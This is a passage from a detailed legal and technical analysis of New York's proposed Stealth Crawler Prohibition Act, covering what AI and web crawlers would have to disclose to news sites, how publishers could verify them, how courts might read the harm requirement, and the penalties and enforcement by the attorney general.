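Link previews do involve news sites, because when someone pastes a link to a story into a messaging app, the app fetches the headline and a picture. The app can identify itself and still show the preview, and since previews encourage people to open the story, a publisher would find it hard to show economic harm. If an accessibility tool that reads pages aloud had to state its purpose, the newspaper would learn that the visitor may be blind. NetChoice doesn't mention this problem.

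Security scanning is a better example for opponents of the bill. Many scanners could identify themselves and still work, but some look for malicious advertisements, which can appear on a newspaper's page without the paper's knowledge. Criminals often program these advertisements to hide from known scanners, so the scanner has to look like a reader, which would make it a stealth crawler. A newspaper would have little reason to complain about an occasional scan, and the attorney general would have little reason to sue, but the scanning company would have to rely on their good sense because no exemption would protect it.

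### Agents sent by readers, and honest mistakes

If a reader sends an AI agent to collect a month's coverage of a trial, the agent is a crawler, since the bill names AI agents, but the operator could be either the reader or the company behind the agent. The reader is an individual who decided to send it, while the company is a business that built it and often runs it on its own servers. NetChoice complains that the bill doesn't settle which of them is responsible when an agent acts "at a customer's direction", and the text supports the complaint.

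Holding the company responsible makes more sense when it runs the agent, because it controls the user-agent string, which most customers have never heard of. That approach fails when a reader runs free agent software on a home computer, because no company is involved in the visit. The choice between company and reader also affects whether the responsible party has done any harm. One reader's agent may open thirty pages, too few for a newspaper to notice, while all the agents of a large AI company may open millions.

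Perplexity has argued that a site should treat an assistant acting for a person as it would treat the person. The bill does the opposite, at least on disclosure. Tim Kennedy of Advance Media New York defended the requirement in CNHI's report, saying, "The bot has to tell the publisher who it works for". An agent works for its user, but the bill requires the name of the company behind the software, so a reader could use an agent without giving their own name to every newspaper it visited. The reader's privacy would be at risk mainly if the publisher treated the reader as the violator and obtained a subpoena.

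NetChoice also objects that the bill has no knowledge requirement for liability. The prohibition does not include a word such as "knowingly", so a company could owe penalties for visiting a covered news source without realising that it was one. A company could avoid that risk by making the disclosures on every site it visits, but it could still violate the bill through a technical error. If a software update accidentally deleted the company's name from the string, the crawler would become a stealth crawler even if nobody at the company noticed.

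The bill does offer some protection. An operator breaks the law only by deploying the crawler, so a household whose internet connection secretly carried a scraper's traffic would have a good defence. Liability also depends on harm to the outlet, although the bill leaves unclear how much proof a court would need. The penalty of $15,000 a day is a maximum, which leaves room for leniency towards an honest mistake.

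Requiring knowledge would make the law harder to enforce. The attorney general would have to prove what a company's engineers knew, mostly from records the company holds, and the companies that hide most carefully would be the hardest to catch. A warning followed by, say, thirty days to correct the problem would protect careless operators without creating that difficulty, but the bill doesn't provide for one.

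### Archives, researchers and reporters

The Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves copies of web pages, accepts that AI companies' anonymous bots are straining publishers' servers, and says its own servers have the same problem. But it joined the groups asking Hochul for a veto because it thinks the bill would harm "good bots" as well as bad ones. Its crawlers, which copy news stories that might otherwise disappear, fall within the bill's definition. Martinez and colleagues note that the bill doesn't expressly exempt non-profits. The Archive could argue that it isn't a business entity, but "association" and "firm" are loose enough terms for a court to disagree. The Library of Congress, which also archives websites, would not face this risk because it is a government body.

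The Archive mainly worries that websites could use the disclosures to block or retaliate against archivists, journalists and researchers. The bill gives publishers no new right to block anyone, and an archive that already crawls under its own name would be no easier to block than before. But many publishers now block crawlers by default. Van Kirk told an industry event that People Inc. went from blocking about 2,100 user agents to more than 30,000 when it decided to block all bots. Such a policy would block a historian's crawler that gave its real name, along with the AI companies' crawlers, unless the historian got permission.

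Supporters see this as the bill's purpose. Danielle Coffey, who heads the News/Media Alliance, told Digiday that bad bots must identify themselves "and then when they do, we can stop them". When Gianaris introduced the bill, the Alliance called it "a set of common-sense rules" that would prevent anonymous and unauthorised access to news sites. The Alliance's answer to the Archive is, in effect, that the publisher should decide which bots are good. That is reasonable when the publisher pays for the servers and the reporting, but less so when the bot's operator is investigating the publisher.

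The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) gives two examples of journalism that needed disguised crawlers. The Markup, a non-profit news site, used crawlers that posed as the Firefox browser to see how Amazon ranked its own brands in search results. ProPublica simulated an ordinary Amazon customer and found that the site steered shoppers towards more expensive products. Both investigations would remain legal under the bill because Amazon's shop is not a news outlet. EFF also cites Facebook's decision to shut down the accounts of researchers who were using automated tools to study misinformation on the site. Their research would remain legal for the same reason.

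The bill would treat a similar investigation of a newspaper differently. A reporter might want to know whether a news site charges loyal readers more for a subscription, or an academic might want to record how its headlines change during an election. EFF says its tracker-blocking tool, Privacy Badger, crawls sites anonymously to find trackers, and news sites are an obvious place to look. A script that announced itself might get different prices or trackers than readers do, or no page at all. Even TollBit's test of scraping vendors, which produced some of the publishers' best evidence, used disguised tools on 30 publishers' sites.

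Some newsroom scripts can identify themselves openly. Can AI See It, a catalogue of bots, quotes New York Times documentation saying that the paper limits its newsgathering scripts' requests and identifies the scripts with custom user-agent strings. Identifying scripts works well for collecting public data, but less well for finding out how a company treats customers when no one appears to be watching.

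The harm requirement would protect most of these projects, since a script that opens a few hundred pages hardly burdens a newspaper. A publisher might complain that it lost subscribers because of the resulting article, but a court could well decide that the article, rather than the crawler, caused the loss. The Archive has more reason to worry, because it copies pages on a large scale and someone who reads the saved copy of a paywalled story may not pay for the original.

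EFF argues that the problem is aggressive crawling, not anonymity, and that technical measures can deal with it. But concealment can make aggressive crawling hard to stop. A site can limit how many pages each visitor may request per minute, but the limit doesn't work when a crawler uses residential proxies, because its requests then appear to come from thousands of slow visitors.

The Archive also objects that the bill would do nothing for Wikipedia, which suffers from the same crawlers. Wikipedia is updated constantly and has far more than 1,000 readers in New York, but it is an encyclopedia whose rules forbid contributors to publish original research, so it would probably fail the tests on public function and spending. The Archive is right about this gap, but protecting Wikipedia and similar sites would worsen its other complaint, because archivists and researchers would have to identify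 themselves in many more places.

An exemption for useful bots could address the Archive's concerns more directly, but it would be difficult to write. Exempting all non-profits would also exempt Common Crawl, a non-profit whose enormous collection of web pages AI companies have used for training. Exempting anyone who makes only a small number of requests would protect most reporters and academics, and a site could easily check the number in its server logs, provided the crawler used a single address. But this would not help the Internet Archive, which has to make many requests to preserve a newspaper.

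## What a crawler would have to disclose

Section 1752 of the bill would require any crawler that visits a covered news source to identify itself in its user-agent string, the line of text that identifies a program to a server, and to disclose what the outlet's content could be used for. The best-known AI crawlers already nearly meet the first requirement. The second is much harder to meet, and some crawlers could never meet it if it is read literally.

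### Software, version and company

In the text published by the New York State Senate, the string must be "valid and accurate". It must state the software product making the request, the version of that product and the company behind it. Six well-known crawlers compare like this:

| Crawler | Names the software | Version | Names the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 1.4 | Only in a link |
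| OAI-SearchBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 1.4 | Only in a link |
| Perplexity-User | Yes | 1.0 | In the crawler's name and a link |
| Googlebot | Yes | 2.1 | In the crawler's name and a link |
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | Yes | 2.0 | Only in a link |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | Not on its help page | Not on its help page |

OpenAI's user-agent strings were current on 2 November 2026, according to Search Engine World. Perplexity's appears in *AI Crawler bots (Claude, ChatGPT, Google)* (2025), and 51Degrees, which helps websites recognise visiting software, recorded the same one in March 2026. Googlebot and CCBot have sent theirs for years. Anthropic names its crawlers on its help page but doesn't print their full strings. ClaudeBot may well still send everything required, because the bill covers what a crawler sends, not what its maker publishes.

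The missing company names are a small problem. A link to a page on OpenAI's own site arguably discloses the company's identity, and if a court disagreed, OpenAI could add its name to its user-agent string in minutes.

The word "accurate" could cause more trouble. OAI-SearchBot's string describes a copy of Chrome on a Mac before naming the crawler, and a crawler in a data centre probably isn't running on a Mac. Crawlers copy browsers' strings partly because some sites send broken pages to software they don't recognise. A strict court could call the string inaccurate, but nearly every browser's string would fail the same test because it starts with "Mozilla". A more sensible test would be whether the string misleads the publisher about who is visiting.

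PPC Land suggests that the version number would let a publisher check whether a given version of a crawler behaves as its documentation describes. That would require the documentation to explain what each version does. OpenAI's documentation listed GPTBot as version 1.3 in May 2026 and 1.4 in July without describing the difference, so a publisher could learn little from the number. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Crawlers Can Update Its User Agent String* (2026) reports that OpenAI also added a note in July saying the number may change.

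The wording also leaves a gap, because the string has to name the company behind the software, which is not always the company using it. Suppose a hedge fund collects business news with a free crawler that someone else wrote. The crawler's string could accurately name the crawler and its maker without mentioning the fund. The attorney general could reply that section 1752 also requires a crawler to disclose "its identity", and that this includes whoever runs it. But the bill defines "operator" and then doesn't use the term here. Since publishers mainly want to know who is taking their stories, the omission looks like a drafting mistake.

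### Where a list of uses could go

The second duty is to disclose the crawler's "specific nature and purpose", including "all uses and purposes" that the outlet's content "could be used for". The crawler must do this when it requests access, in a format the publisher can access. The bill doesn't prescribe that format. The following request, from an invented company called Harbor Search, is an illustration of how a crawler might comply:

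```
GET /local/school-budget HTTP/1.1
User-Agent: HarborBot/2.3 (Harbor Search Inc.)
Crawler-Uses: search index; AI answers; AI training
Crawler-Uses-Page: (address of a page explaining each use)
Signature-Agent: (address where Harbor publishes its keys)
Signature-Input: (what the signature covers; when it expires)
Signature: (the signature)
```

The user-agent line covers the first duty. The two "Crawler-Uses" lines are made up for this example, because no standard header exists for the purpose. The last three lines sign the request, which the bill doesn't require.

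A header arrives with the request, so no one could dispute the timing of the disclosure. But web servers usually record the user-agent string and ignore headers they don't recognize. A small newspaper would have to change its server settings to see Harbor's list, and a court might decide that the list wasn't accessible.

A linked page is easier to read and closer to what companies do now. GPTBot's string already links to a page about the crawler. The page would have to be online when the crawler visited, which should satisfy the timing rule, but Harbor could rewrite it a month later. OpenAI's removal of the robots.txt commitment for ChatGPT-User shows how quickly such documentation can change. A publisher relying on the page would need dated copies.

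If the signature also covered the list of uses, Harbor could not later deny sending the list or claim that it had listed different uses. But the newspaper would have to save the signed headers, and that would be hard for an outlet with one part-time technician.

### A crawler that can't know

Common Crawl, whose archive of web pages anyone can download, is a hard case for the second duty. When CCBot requests the school budget story, Common Crawl knows why it wants the page, but not who will download the archive in three years or what they will do with it.

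The phrase "could be used for" covers uses by anyone, planned or not. A linguist might count the verbs in the story, and a bank might use it to train a model that trades municipal bonds. Common Crawl could declare "any use by anyone", which would be complete and true but useless to the publisher and hard to call "specific". On this reading, CCBot would be a stealth crawler however honest Common Crawl was, though not necessarily an illegal one.

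A court could instead read the duty as covering only the operator's own uses. Common Crawl would then declare that it was building a public archive. That is workable, but publishers would not learn about much of the later reuse. An AI company that trained on the archived story would never have visited the newspaper's site, so section 1752 would not require it to disclose anything. As a compromise, Common Crawl could also declare the kinds of reuse it knows about, such as AI training and academic research. This seems the most sensible reading, but nothing in the text limits the list to known uses.

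Publishers have acted against Common Crawl without needing a list. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, found that 41.3% of the sites it checked disallowed CCBot in robots.txt, compared with 38.5% for ByteDance's Bytespider. PPC Land reports that in May 2026 news publishers formally demanded that Common Crawl stop unauthorised scraping. Publishers could block the crawler and make this demand because CCBot identifies itself and they already knew what happens to its archive.

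AI companies have a milder version of the same problem. For GPTBot, "training" might be enough, or the list might have to cover what people do with the trained model, which could be almost anything. Companies would also have trouble listing uses for products that don't exist yet. A search engine that copied a news story in 2015 could hardly have listed AI summaries.

### Is the duty unworkable?

NetChoice, the technology trade association, accepts that the user-agent requirement builds on an existing standard. It calls the second duty "operationally unworkable", arguing that no company could disclose every downstream use in real time and that the industry has no similar practice.

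The claim about practice is only partly right. OpenAI says in its documentation that it uses OAI-AdsBot, which visits pages that advertisers submit to ChatGPT, to check that the page is safe and to decide when the advertisement is relevant. It also says that it doesn't train its foundation models on the data. That is close to what a publisher would want from section 1752. Anthropic also describes a purpose for each of its three crawlers. But companies don't promise that such descriptions are complete or send them with every request.

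The bill doesn't impose a protocol or tell the attorney general to write technical rules, although NetChoice also warns that a special New York rule would lock operators into a "rigid protocol". The lack of a protocol may cause more trouble than a rigid one. Each company could choose its own format, and a newspaper visited by fifty crawlers might have to read fifty differently organised web pages.

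Martinez and colleagues, the lawyers at ZwillGen, raise the narrower objection that the required detail may not fit in a user-agent string. But the bill requires only the software, version and company to go there, and lets the operator choose where to list the uses. If the operator did put the list in the string, a reasonable one would fit, though an exhaustive one might not, because common server software accepts headers of around 8,000 characters. The lawyers' criticism that the bill offers little technical guidance is stronger.

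A company worried about penalties would probably list too many uses, because leaving one out turns its crawler into a stealth crawler, while the bill sets no penalty for naming an extra one. Lawyers would be tempted to write "search, AI training, research, analytics and product development" for every crawler, much as they do in privacy policies. The disclosure would then not help a publisher that wanted to admit search engines but refuse AI training. The word "specific" gives the attorney general some grounds to object, and a company might also hesitate to list uses that would get its crawler blocked.

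Supporters usually make the case for disclosure in general terms. In Talkers' *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act Passes* (2026), David Donovan of the New York State Broadcasters Association says the bill protects newsrooms from "unauthorized access by Big Tech". PPC Land makes the more practical argument that a publisher that doesn't know who is crawling its site can't ask for its content to be removed or check whether a crawler does what its operator promised.

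A better argument for the list is that one crawl can serve several purposes, as OpenAI's may for search and training. Google lets sites refuse some AI uses by naming "Google-Extended" in robots.txt, but no crawler of that name exists, and Google's ordinary crawlers fetch the pages. A declaration would record a company's stated purpose, which a server log can't do. If a newspaper later learned in a lawsuit that a company had trained a model on pages it had fetched "for search", the declaration would be useful evidence.

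That benefit doesn't require a complete list of possible uses. If the legislature changed "could be used for" to "the operator uses or plans to use", publishers would keep most of the benefit and Common Crawl could comply. Companies might still object on constitutional grounds to the state making them describe their plans.

### Checking who sent the request

A crawler's declaration of who runs it is of little use if others can copy it, as they can a user-agent string. Publishers have three main ways to check whether a request comes from the company it names.

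The simplest way to verify a crawler's identity is to compare its IP address with a published list, as a newspaper can already do for OpenAI's crawlers. Anthropic also publishes a list but advises against blocking the addresses on it, because a blocked crawler can't read the site's robots.txt file.

A reverse DNS lookup works without a list. The domain name system can turn an address into a name as well as the reverse. PlainSignal (2025) describes the check as two lookups:

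1. Look up the visitor's IP address and see whether the resulting name belongs to the company's domain.
2. Look up that name and see whether it leads back to the same IP address.

The second step is needed because whoever controls an IP address can give it a misleading name. An impostor could label its machine as one of Google's, but it couldn't make Google's domain point back to that machine. The method works only if the company has set up both records.

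Both checks fail when a crawler moves to a new address before its operator updates the records. Web Bot Auth avoids this by attaching proof of identity to each request. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one private and publishes the other on a domain it controls. The crawler signs each request with the private key, and the newspaper's server fetches the public key to check the signature. Someone who copied HarborBot's user-agent string could not produce a valid signature without Harbor's private key.

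A valid signature proves only that the sender holds a key belonging to a certain domain. It doesn't prove that the company behind the domain is respectable or actually operates the crawler. Cloudflare, for example, rents out browsers that customers control with software. According to its documentation, the signatures on these browsers' requests prove that the requests came from Cloudflare's service, but the publisher may care more about which customer sent them. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI agents, which stand between a site and the people they act for.

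It is not always easy to tell which crawlers sign their requests. Cloudflare Radar, Cloudflare's public directory of bots, has a field for the address of each crawler's keys. For Perplexity-User, that field links to Perplexity's published list of IP addresses. This may be a mistake in the directory, and it doesn't show whether Perplexity signs its requests.

None of these checks can confirm the list of uses. Once the story has left the server, the newspaper can't see whether Harbor put it in a search index or a training set. The newspaper might expose some false declarations by planting unique text, as researchers did to trace AI products' sources, but only if the text turns up in an answer.

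The checks also can't find a crawler that declares nothing. *FP-Agent* (2026) tested ways of detecting seven AI agents that operate real browsers. Cloudflare's bot detection caught one of them, while the paper's own system caught all seven from how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. But a small publisher would need someone to build and maintain such a system, and agent makers could learn to imitate people better.

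### Unfinished standards

Web Bot Auth comes from work at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Its specifications are still drafts, although Cloudflare already uses the method. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) says that identifying AI agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, and asks what such identification would mean for the people who use agents.

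Some opponents of the bill also dislike the direction of the standards work. Noble (2026), in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, defends automated access to public information as a central benefit of an open internet. Signing is optional for now, but if large sites began to refuse unsigned requests, a researcher with a homemade crawler would have to set up keys or lose access to those sites. That concern seems reasonable even if signing itself is harmless.

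Another IETF group, AI Preferences, is working on a way for sites to tell crawlers how others may use their content. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the group has adopted two drafts, one defining the kinds of use and the other explaining how to attach a preference to content. *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), the August version of the second draft, proposes a "Content-Usage" line that a site could put in robots.txt or send with each page.

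Cooper reports that the group has nearly agreed on what counts as AI training and has provisionally agreed on what counts as search. It is still arguing about the uses in between, such as an AI system that reads a news story to answer a user's question. If the group settles on definitions, a crawler could use them to declare its purposes under the bill.

While that debate continues, the largest companies have backed a simpler signal. On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted a proposal that lets a site refuse AI training without naming each company's crawler. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces the draft's example:

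```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line gives a purpose where a crawler's name would normally go. The site refuses AI training on everything except its press kit. Microsoft will honour the signal from 1 February 2027, and Google plans to do so early that year. Anthropic says it has begun to recognise the signal and is extending support across its services. If a site's robots.txt also has a rule for ClaudeBot, Anthropic will follow that rule instead. OpenAI expects to add support within months. Its *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary and says the existing controls remain in place.

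The IETF has not endorsed the proposal. According to its page for Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, the draft has no formal standing, and anyone may submit such a document. Cooper expects it could become the usual method anyway because of the companies behind it. Cooper also points out that the proposal has no equivalent for search, although Google and Microsoft, which dominate web search, both support it.

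The bill doesn't require a crawler to sign its requests, obey robots.txt or honour a site's preferences. HarborBot could declare that it was collecting text for AI training, ignore a newspaper's instruction not to collect its text, and still comply with section 1752. Leaving even one use off its list would make it a stealth crawler, even if it signed every request and followed every instruction.

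## What counts as a violation, and what the attorney general could do

If HarborBot left a use off its list, it would be a stealth crawler, but Harbor Search would not necessarily have broken the law. Section 1753, in the text published by the New York State Senate, makes it a violation to deploy a stealth crawler in a way that "would damage, impair or burden" the running of a covered news source, or would otherwise cause a news source economic harm. Section 1754(1) lets the attorney general sue the operator. The law's reach depends heavily on how strictly judges read the harm requirement, because many crawlers would fail to make every disclosure, and it would often be hard to link a particular loss to any one of them.

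### Is failing to disclose enough?

Published descriptions of the bill differ on whether a violation requires harm. EFF says the bill would make it illegal to crawl news sites without revealing the operator and all possible uses of the data, and doesn't mention the harm requirement. Clark Hill's *New York Ends Legislative Session Focused on Surveillance Pricing and Website Crawlers* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the attorney general could sue over a breach of any of the bill's "requirements/prohibitions", which would include the disclosure duty. But Martinez and colleagues, lawyers at ZwillGen, describe a ban on deploying stealth crawlers in a harmful manner.

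The text gives the broader reading some support. Under Section 1752, a crawler "shall disclose" its identity and purpose, which is how statutes usually impose a duty. In the April version, the disclosures appeared only inside the definition of a stealth crawler. The May amendment moved them to their own section and added the word "shall", and a lawyer for the state could argue that the legislature made these changes to create a separate duty.

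I think the narrower reading is stronger, though.

The attorney general may sue only over acts "stated to be unlawful", and only section 1753 calls anything a violation. Section 1752 imposes its duty on the crawler, which is software and can't pay a penalty. If every failure to disclose were unlawful, section 1753 would also be redundant, since a stealth crawler is by definition one that hasn't made the disclosures. Courts try not to read a statute in a way that makes one of its sections redundant. The official summary on the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9934A* (2026) page also includes the harm in what it says the bill prohibits.

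On this reading, an operator violates the law only if it both fails to make a required disclosure and deploys the crawler harmfully, but the harm doesn't have to result from the concealment. Suppose Harbor discloses HarborBot's name and all its uses but omits its version number, and the crawler requests pages so fast that it slows a newspaper's site. Harbor would be liable even though the missing number had nothing to do with the slowdown. Another operator that made every disclosure could slow the site just as much without violating this law.

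### Harm without proof of injury

Section 1754(1) appears to remove part of the harm requirement. Once a court is satisfied that the defendant has violated the article, "no proof shall be required that any person has been injured thereby". NetChoice, a technology trade association, concludes that economic harm is undefined and "explicitly does not require proof of actual injury", which it calls an invitation to speculative claims.

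NetChoice is right that the bill doesn't define economic harm. Its second point is weaker, because the clause applies only after the court has found a violation, and harm is part of the violation. Because section 1753 uses the word "would," a court could give effect to both provisions. The attorney general would have to prove that Harbor deployed its crawler in a way that would burden a site, but wouldn't need to find a reader who gave up waiting or a publisher who paid a larger hosting bill. The proof could be, for instance, logs of 50 requests a second to a server that can handle 60.

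This works well for server load, which an engineer can measure, but less well for lost readers. If the attorney general argued that a crawler would cause a newspaper to lose subscribers because a chatbot would summarise its stories, the evidence might be an economist's forecast, and NetChoice's worry about speculation would be reasonable. The company could reply that any loss came from how the chatbot used the stories, not how the crawler fetched them. The phrase "otherwise cause" is loose enough that this reply might not succeed. Martinez and colleagues note that the bill gives no guidance on how the attorney general should decide which uses cause harm.

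The no-proof clause probably came from older New York statutes. New York State Senate's *Enforcement*, a section of the same General Business Law, has almost identical wording. Under another section, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 535*, the attorney general doesn't have to prove that anyone was "misled or deceived or otherwise damaged". Such a clause causes little difficulty in a law that bans a practice outright, because the practice is unlawful whether or not it has a victim, but the crawler bill makes harm part of the violation. The April version had the same harm requirement but not the clause, which was added in May along with enforcement by the attorney general.

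Both older sections also excuse the attorney general from proving that the defendant acted knowingly or intentionally. The crawler bill omits this provision. A company could argue that the omission was deliberate, so the state must prove knowledge. That argument would probably fail, because section 1753 doesn't mention knowledge, but it gives companies a slightly stronger defense than NetChoice's letter suggests.

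### What courts have counted as a burden

The wording of section 1753 resembles trespass to chattels, an old civil wrong that consists of interfering with someone's movable property. Website owners have used that claim against crawlers since around 2000. A judge deciding what "burden" means would probably look at those cases, though they wouldn't control the meaning of a new statute.

The best-known case involved Bidder's Edge, which copied listings from more than a hundred auction sites so that buyers could search them all in one place. eBay allowed this for 90 days in 1999 while the two companies negotiated a licence. The talks failed, and when Bidder's Edge later resumed crawling, eBay blocked 169 IP addresses. Bidder's Edge got round the blocks with rotating proxy servers. It was sending about 100,000 requests a day, which eBay said was between 1.11% and 1.53% of the load on its listing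 servers.

eBay had no evidence that the crawling had crashed anything or driven customers away. It compared the crawler to an army of 100,000 robots checking prices in a competitor's shop. The federal judge, Whyte (2000), in *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.*, found the comparison inappropriate, since the robots would make up fewer than two in every hundred customers and nobody would see them. He nevertheless ordered Bidder's Edge to stop crawling until the trial. Bidder's Edge was using capacity that belonged to eBay, and if the court allowed it, other companies would probably do the same until the site suffered.

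The court in Register.com v. Verio applied similar reasoning under New York law. Register.com sold internet domain names, and Verio used a software robot to collect registrants' contact details for marketing. The district court's order lists trespass under New York common law among the claims. Register.com estimated that the robot took up about 2.3% of its system resources. According to SCN's *Trespass*, a reposted column about the ruling, Judge Jones said Verio had "thoroughly undercut" that estimate but still found harm, because the robot occupied "some" of the system's capacity and others might do the same.

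Verio appealed, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit left the injunction in place in *Register.com, Inc. v. Verio, Inc.* (2004). LexPlug's case summary, *Register.com, Inc. v. Verio, Inc.*, describes the rule as covering software that takes a "significant portion" of a system's capacity and would probably cause harm if others imitated it. That standard is harder to meet than "some", though considering the harm from imitators makes it easier.

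California's highest court set a stricter test for trespass in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six mass emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 employee addresses over 21 months, and Intel sued. The majority held that an electronic message is not a trespass if it neither damages the computer system nor impairs its functioning. Intel's computers had worked normally. The vote was four to three, according to Internet Library, which summarises internet cases.

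A New York judge could follow either line of cases. If using any capacity is a burden, as in the eBay case, almost every regular crawler burdens the sites it visits, so the harm requirement excludes very little. If the judge followed the California court, the attorney general would need evidence of slow pages, a crash or some other impairment. The bill doesn't settle the question, since it doesn't qualify "burden" with a word such as "substantially". But it lists "burden" separately from "damage" and "impair", which suggests something milder than impairment is enough.

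Even a judge who read "burden" strictly would have to consider economic harm, which goes beyond trespass. Intel's employees had lost working time to the emails, and its technical staff had spent time trying to block them. The California court ruled that neither was an injury to the computers. Under the New York bill, a newspaper's spending on software to detect hidden crawlers could well count as economic harm. That may be the attorney general's most practical argument, because the newspaper would have an invoice for the software and needs it because of hidden crawlers. It would still be hard to show how much of the cost was due to any one crawler.

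### Injunctions and daily penalties

The attorney general could ask for an injunction, a court order to stop the violation. A court ordered Bidder's Edge to stop copying eBay's listings by robot unless eBay gave written permission. An injunction under the bill would probably be narrower, because Harbor could comply by making the disclosures and then keep crawling. The attorney general could also seek a preliminary injunction during the case, or sue an operator who was "about to" break the law. Speed would matter because a crawler can copy a small newspaper's archive long before a trial.

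The court could also impose a penalty of up to $15,000 per day for each violation, but the bill doesn't define a single violation. Martinez and colleagues ask whether the count would depend on separate crawls or on the number of days. Suppose HarborBot visits three newspapers every day for 30 days without listing its uses, requests 1,000 pages a day from each, and burdens all three sites. The maximum depends on what the court counts:

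| What counts as one violation | Calculation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The whole operation | 1 × 30 days × $15,000 | $450,000 |
| Crawling one site | 3 × 30 days × $15,000 | $1.35 million |
| One page request | 3,000 × 30 days × $15,000 | $1.35 billion |

A court would almost certainly reject counting every request as a violation, since that makes little sense with a daily rate. Counting by site fits the text best, because section 1753 refers to the operation of "a covered news source". The attorney general would then have to show that the crawling would harm each of the three newspapers, which could be difficult if one had a much larger server than the others.

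The number of days is also open to dispute. If HarborBot visited only on days 1, 8, 15, 22 and 29, and only those days counted, Harbor would owe at most $75,000 for the whole operation. The attorney general could argue that Harbor had deployed its crawler for the entire month, which would bring the maximum back to $450,000.

These amounts are large compared with the damages eBay claimed in its case against Bidder's Edge. eBay put its damages at between $45,323 and $61,804 for ten months, or about $150 to $200 a day. The bill's daily maximum is 75 to 100 times as much. Whyte thought even eBay's calculation was flawed, because it charged Bidder's Edge a share of eBay's general expenses rather than the added cost of the crawling. The older section with the nearly identical no-proof clause allows at most $1,000 per violation. Clark Hill says the One Fair Price Act, a pricing bill the legislature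 passed in the same session, would set penalties of $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for later ones, and mentions no daily rate.

For a small company, $450,000 could be ruinous. For a large AI company, a full year of violations would cost at most about $5.5 million if the court treated them as one violation, which might be cheaper than paying for licences. Counting each site separately would greatly raise that maximum, since a general-purpose crawler may visit hundreds of covered news sources. The judge could set any amount below the maximum, but the bill doesn't list factors to consider, such as the company's size or whether it fixed the problem promptly.

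### The right to sue that disappeared

The first version of the bill gave publishers a private right of action, meaning they could sue operators themselves, and gave the attorney general no role. In the April text from the New York State Senate, a publisher could ask for an injunction and recover its actual monetary loss or $10,000 for each violation, whichever was greater. A publisher that won could also recover its attorneys' fees.

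In the HarborBot example, if a month's crawling of one site counted as one violation, the three newspapers could have claimed at least $10,000 each, or $30,000 in total. If every day counted separately, the total would have been $900,000. A small newspaper could seldom have proved a $10,000 loss from one crawler, so the fixed sum would have mattered more than the right to recover actual losses. The prospect of recovering legal fees would also have made it easier to find a lawyer.

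The version that passed removed all of this and gave enforcement to the attorney general. Several reports of the vote missed the change. Radio Ink told broadcasters that the bill "creates a private right of action", and The Desk's *New York lawmakers approve bill limiting AI crawling of news articles* (2026) also reported that publishers and broadcasters could pursue violators. TollBit made the same mistake when comparing New York's bill with the federal one. The error may have come from the bill's supporters. Both trade reports quote Diane Kennedy, president of the New York News Publishers Association, who praises the bill's "meaningful private right of action for journalism providers" in Radio Ink's longer quotation.

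New York courts occasionally recognise a right to sue that a statute doesn't mention. Publishers could ask for one here, but they would be unlikely to succeed, because the legislature considered such a right and replaced it. They can still use the subpoena to identify a suspected violator, and bring any claims they have under other laws, such as trespass or copyright.

### Leaving it to the attorney general

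The change deals with much of NetChoice's complaint about litigation. NetChoice warned of a "plaintiff-friendly standard" in its letter of 4 June, but by then only the attorney general could sue. A publisher who stood to win at least $10,000 might sue over a missing version number to extract a settlement. The attorney general would gain nothing personally from such a case and would have to defend it publicly. The attorney general's office could also decide to leave an archive or an academic alone, although the bill doesn't require this.

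Publishers wouldn't control whether the law is enforced. A weekly newspaper that found a disguised crawler in its logs would have to persuade the attorney general's office to take the case, in competition with complaints about fraud, wages and rents. The bill doesn't require the office to respond. Even if the state won, the newspaper would get none of the money, because the bill provides for penalties but not compensation.

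The attorney general may already be able to act against some stealth crawling under section 349 of the General Business Law, the state's main consumer protection statute (New York State Senate, *Deceptive acts and practices unlawful*, 2025). As amended from 17 February 2026, the statute covers unfair as well as deceptive practices, counts substantial injury to people other than consumers, and lets the attorney general sue whether or not the conduct is aimed at consumers. Disguising a crawler as Chrome to get past a newspaper's block could plausibly be deceptive. To prove it unfair, the attorney general would have to show that the newspaper couldn't reasonably avoid the injury and that benefits to consumers or competition didn't outweigh it.

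The crawler bill would spare the attorney general from weighing those costs and benefits, and it would add the daily penalty. But it lacks some useful provisions of section 349. That section allows restitution, so a court could order a company to return money it obtained unlawfully. It also generally requires the attorney general to notify a business and give it five business days to explain why the state shouldn't sue. A similar requirement in the crawler bill would help companies that made honest mistakes.

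Section 349 and the two older sections also expressly authorise the attorney general to take evidence and issue subpoenas before going to court. The crawler bill lets publishers obtain a subpoena but does not expressly give the attorney general these powers. The office could probably rely on its general powers to investigate repeated illegality in business, so the omission may not matter much. It would matter more in a case about a single crawl, where most of the evidence of who sent the crawler and why would be in the company's own records.

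Operators abroad are the hardest to reach. Section 349 expressly covers businesses outside New York that do business in the state, while the crawler bill doesn't specify where an operator must be. A foreign AI company with an office or customers in New York would have reasons to obey a court there. A scraping vendor with neither could ignore the injunction and the penalty, and courts in many countries refuse to collect penalties for a foreign government. They are more willing to enforce a private judgment for damages, so a publisher that had identified the vendor and proved its own actual loss under the April version might have had a better chance of collecting than the attorney general.

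## Subpoenas to find out who runs a crawler

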